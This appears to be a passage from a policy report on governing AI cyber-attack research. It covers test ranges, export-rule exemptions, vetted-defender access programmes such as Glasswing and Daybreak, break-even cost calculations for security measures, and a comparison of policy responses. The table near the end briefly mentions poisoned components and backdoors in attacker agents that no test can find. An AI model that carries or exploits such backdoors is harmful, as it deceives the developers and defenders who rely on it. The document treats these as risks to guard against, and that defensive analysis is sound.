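This would help researchers find out whether good results in a simulator depend on the simulator's errors. Hicks and colleagues consider it critical to check a simplified environment against realistic software and networks.

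Scores can still reveal something about the network. A score with 100 possible values carries at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information, so 20 tests carry at most 133 bits. A network of 13 computers has 78 possible links between pairs, so a complete map needs only 78 bits. In theory, someone could design 20 agents whose scores revealed the whole map. A network of 1,000 computers has 499,500 possible links, so 20 scores could reveal only a tiny part of its map. A range that uses a small network should limit the number of tests, round the scores and change the network regularly.

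The researchers also lose the chance to see why their agent failed. Staff at the range could recreate a few of the failures on a synthetic network and send them to the researchers to study, though this would take staff time.

### Research exemptions and duties that grow with capability

US export rules exempt published material, but that does not help people who need to discuss a result before they publish it. Governments could extend the exemption to registered projects that aim to publish their results or repair a flaw. To prevent abuse, they could limit it to named participants and exclude working attack tools. Bratus's smart-grid research would have qualified, even though his agreement with the manufacturer kept some details confidential.

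Matching security duties to what an agent can do also reduces the research time lost. Suppose a university has ten projects of equal value. Eight use attackers that exist only in a simulation, one connects an attacker to real tools, and one has an agent ready for a live network. If strict security takes 5% of a project's time, applying it to all ten takes half a project-year each year. Applying it only to the last two takes a tenth of a project-year and covers most of the danger. The university should reassess a project whenever someone gives its agent a new tool or more authority.

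### Admitting vetted defenders

Companies can also restrict a powerful model to defenders they have vetted, which denies it to the public but lets some useful work continue. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners use the model mainly to find flaws in their own code, and some also use it to write fixes.

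In June Anthropic announced about 150 more places for organisations in more than 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The new group covered industries that the first had largely missed, including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on an electricity company with 40 substations is unlikely to affect that many, but the company might benefit if the maker of its control software took part.

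The programme is small compared with the need. Anthropic says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 places it had announced by June would cover about 0.1%.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, accepts individuals as well as organisations. It has two levels above ordinary access.

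| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Businesses and other organisations |
| Main uses | Malware analysis, incident response, checking and repairing flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits, controlled research into flaws |
| What changes | Some general models refuse fewer security requests | More models refuse fewer requests, and specialised cyber models become available |
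| Main limits | The newest and most capable general models keep their normal safeguards | The most advanced cyber model needs separate approval |

Individuals must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI can still reject people who meet these conditions. An independent researcher can therefore apply to use Blue to study malware, but normally can't use Red to build a realistic attacker agent.

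Approved users also can't resell Daybreak or build it into a product for customers, so a small firm can't use this access to sell a defence agent based on it. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for such products. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced in August that OpenAI was expanding the programme so that security companies could use its cyber models in their products and services. The electricity company might therefore benefit through a supplier without gaining access itself.

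In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, prioritising defenders with few resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). It aimed to use the money within six months. The subsidies lower the price of access but do not help researchers who fail the vetting.

Admitting more defenders also gives attackers more accounts to steal. If each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is 22% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and 63% with 200. Physical security keys and limits on each account can reduce the danger without excluding small organisations.

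Both companies decide who may study their most capable models, including whether to give access to researchers who might criticise them. They could make this fairer by publishing their criteria, setting a deadline for decisions, reserving places for universities and letting an independent body hear appeals.

### When a measure is worth its cost

The earlier cost test for safeguards can also weigh a security measure against the research it delays. Let *p*₀ be the yearly chance of theft without the measure and *p*₁ the chance with it. *L* is the loss from a theft, *V* is the value of a year's research, and *c* is the share of that value that the measure costs. The measure pays when

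$$(p_0 - p_1)L > cV, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{L}{V} > \frac{c}{p_0 - p_1}$$

Suppose a measure reduces the chance of theft from 10% to 4% but loses 5% of a year's research. It is worthwhile only if a theft would do more harm than losing about 83% of a year's research (0.05 ÷ 0.06). If a year's research is worth £2 million, the measure costs £100,000 a year, and a theft would have to cost more than about £1.67 million to justify it.

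| Assumption | Yearly chance of theft | Research lost | A theft must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% to 4% | 5% | 0.83 years' research |
| The measure works less well | 10% to 8% | 5% | 2.5 years' research |
| Theft is rarer to begin with | 2% to 0.8% | 5% | 4.2 years' research |
| The measure is more disruptive | 10% to 4% | 10% | 1.7 years' research |
| The measure covers only the attacker agent | 10% to 5% | 1% | 0.2 years' research |

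Narrow measures can be good value. The one in the last row prevents slightly fewer thefts than the first measure but costs a fifth as much.

The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a stolen attacker agent would raise the chance of a blackout by 5 percentage points, and a blackout would cost the electricity company £5 million and its customers £40 million, as in the earlier example. The expected loss from the theft is £250,000 for the company alone, well below the break-even point of £1.67 million. Including the customers' losses raises it to £2.25 million, so the measure is worth its cost.

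The break-even point also depends on the period considered, because the developer loses some research to the measure every year but a thief may need to succeed only once. Over five years, the measure reduces the chance of at least one theft from 41% to 18%, and the developer loses a quarter of a year's research. If only the first theft does any harm, the break-even point rises from 0.83 to about 1.1 years' research. It would fall again if the developer regularly replaced the agent, since each new version would be a new secret to protect.

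Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but a developer can still run the calculation with the lowest and highest values it considers plausible. If the measure is worthwhile at both values, the exact numbers don't matter. If it is worthwhile at only one, the developer could try the measure on one project first.

### Comparing the three responses

The break-even test applies to each of the responses that Lohn and colleagues suggested, but their effects and costs differ.

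| | Sharing | Security standards | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful against | Poisoned components that many developers use | Preventable theft and tampering at a developer or supplier | Lawful sales of attack tools to hostile buyers |
| Least useful against | Developers who hide their own failures | Backdoors that no test can find | Theft, and poisoned files from abroad |
| Main cost to research | Time to prepare and check reports | Staff time, equipment and slower changes | Licence delays, lost collaborators and lost access to models |
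| Who bears most of the cost | The organisation that reports | Small teams, relative to their budgets | Foreign researchers and international teams |
| Evidence of the cost | Little measurement | Official estimates for firms, but few figures for research teams | A few direct cases, many forecasts, and large studies of related policies |
| How to reduce it | Fund the checking of reports and protect those who share | Apply strict duties only to dangerous tools and live agents | Name specific attack tools and exempt research and repair |

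The responses also differ in how easily a government can reverse them. It can lift a restriction, but it can't recall an attacker agent that thousands of people have downloaded, which favours a short delay before releasing an agent whose dangers are unclear. Long restrictions can do lasting damage too, because researchers who have moved abroad or changed field may not return. A government could therefore restrict a new attacker agent for six months and renew the restriction only if it publishes evidence for doing so.
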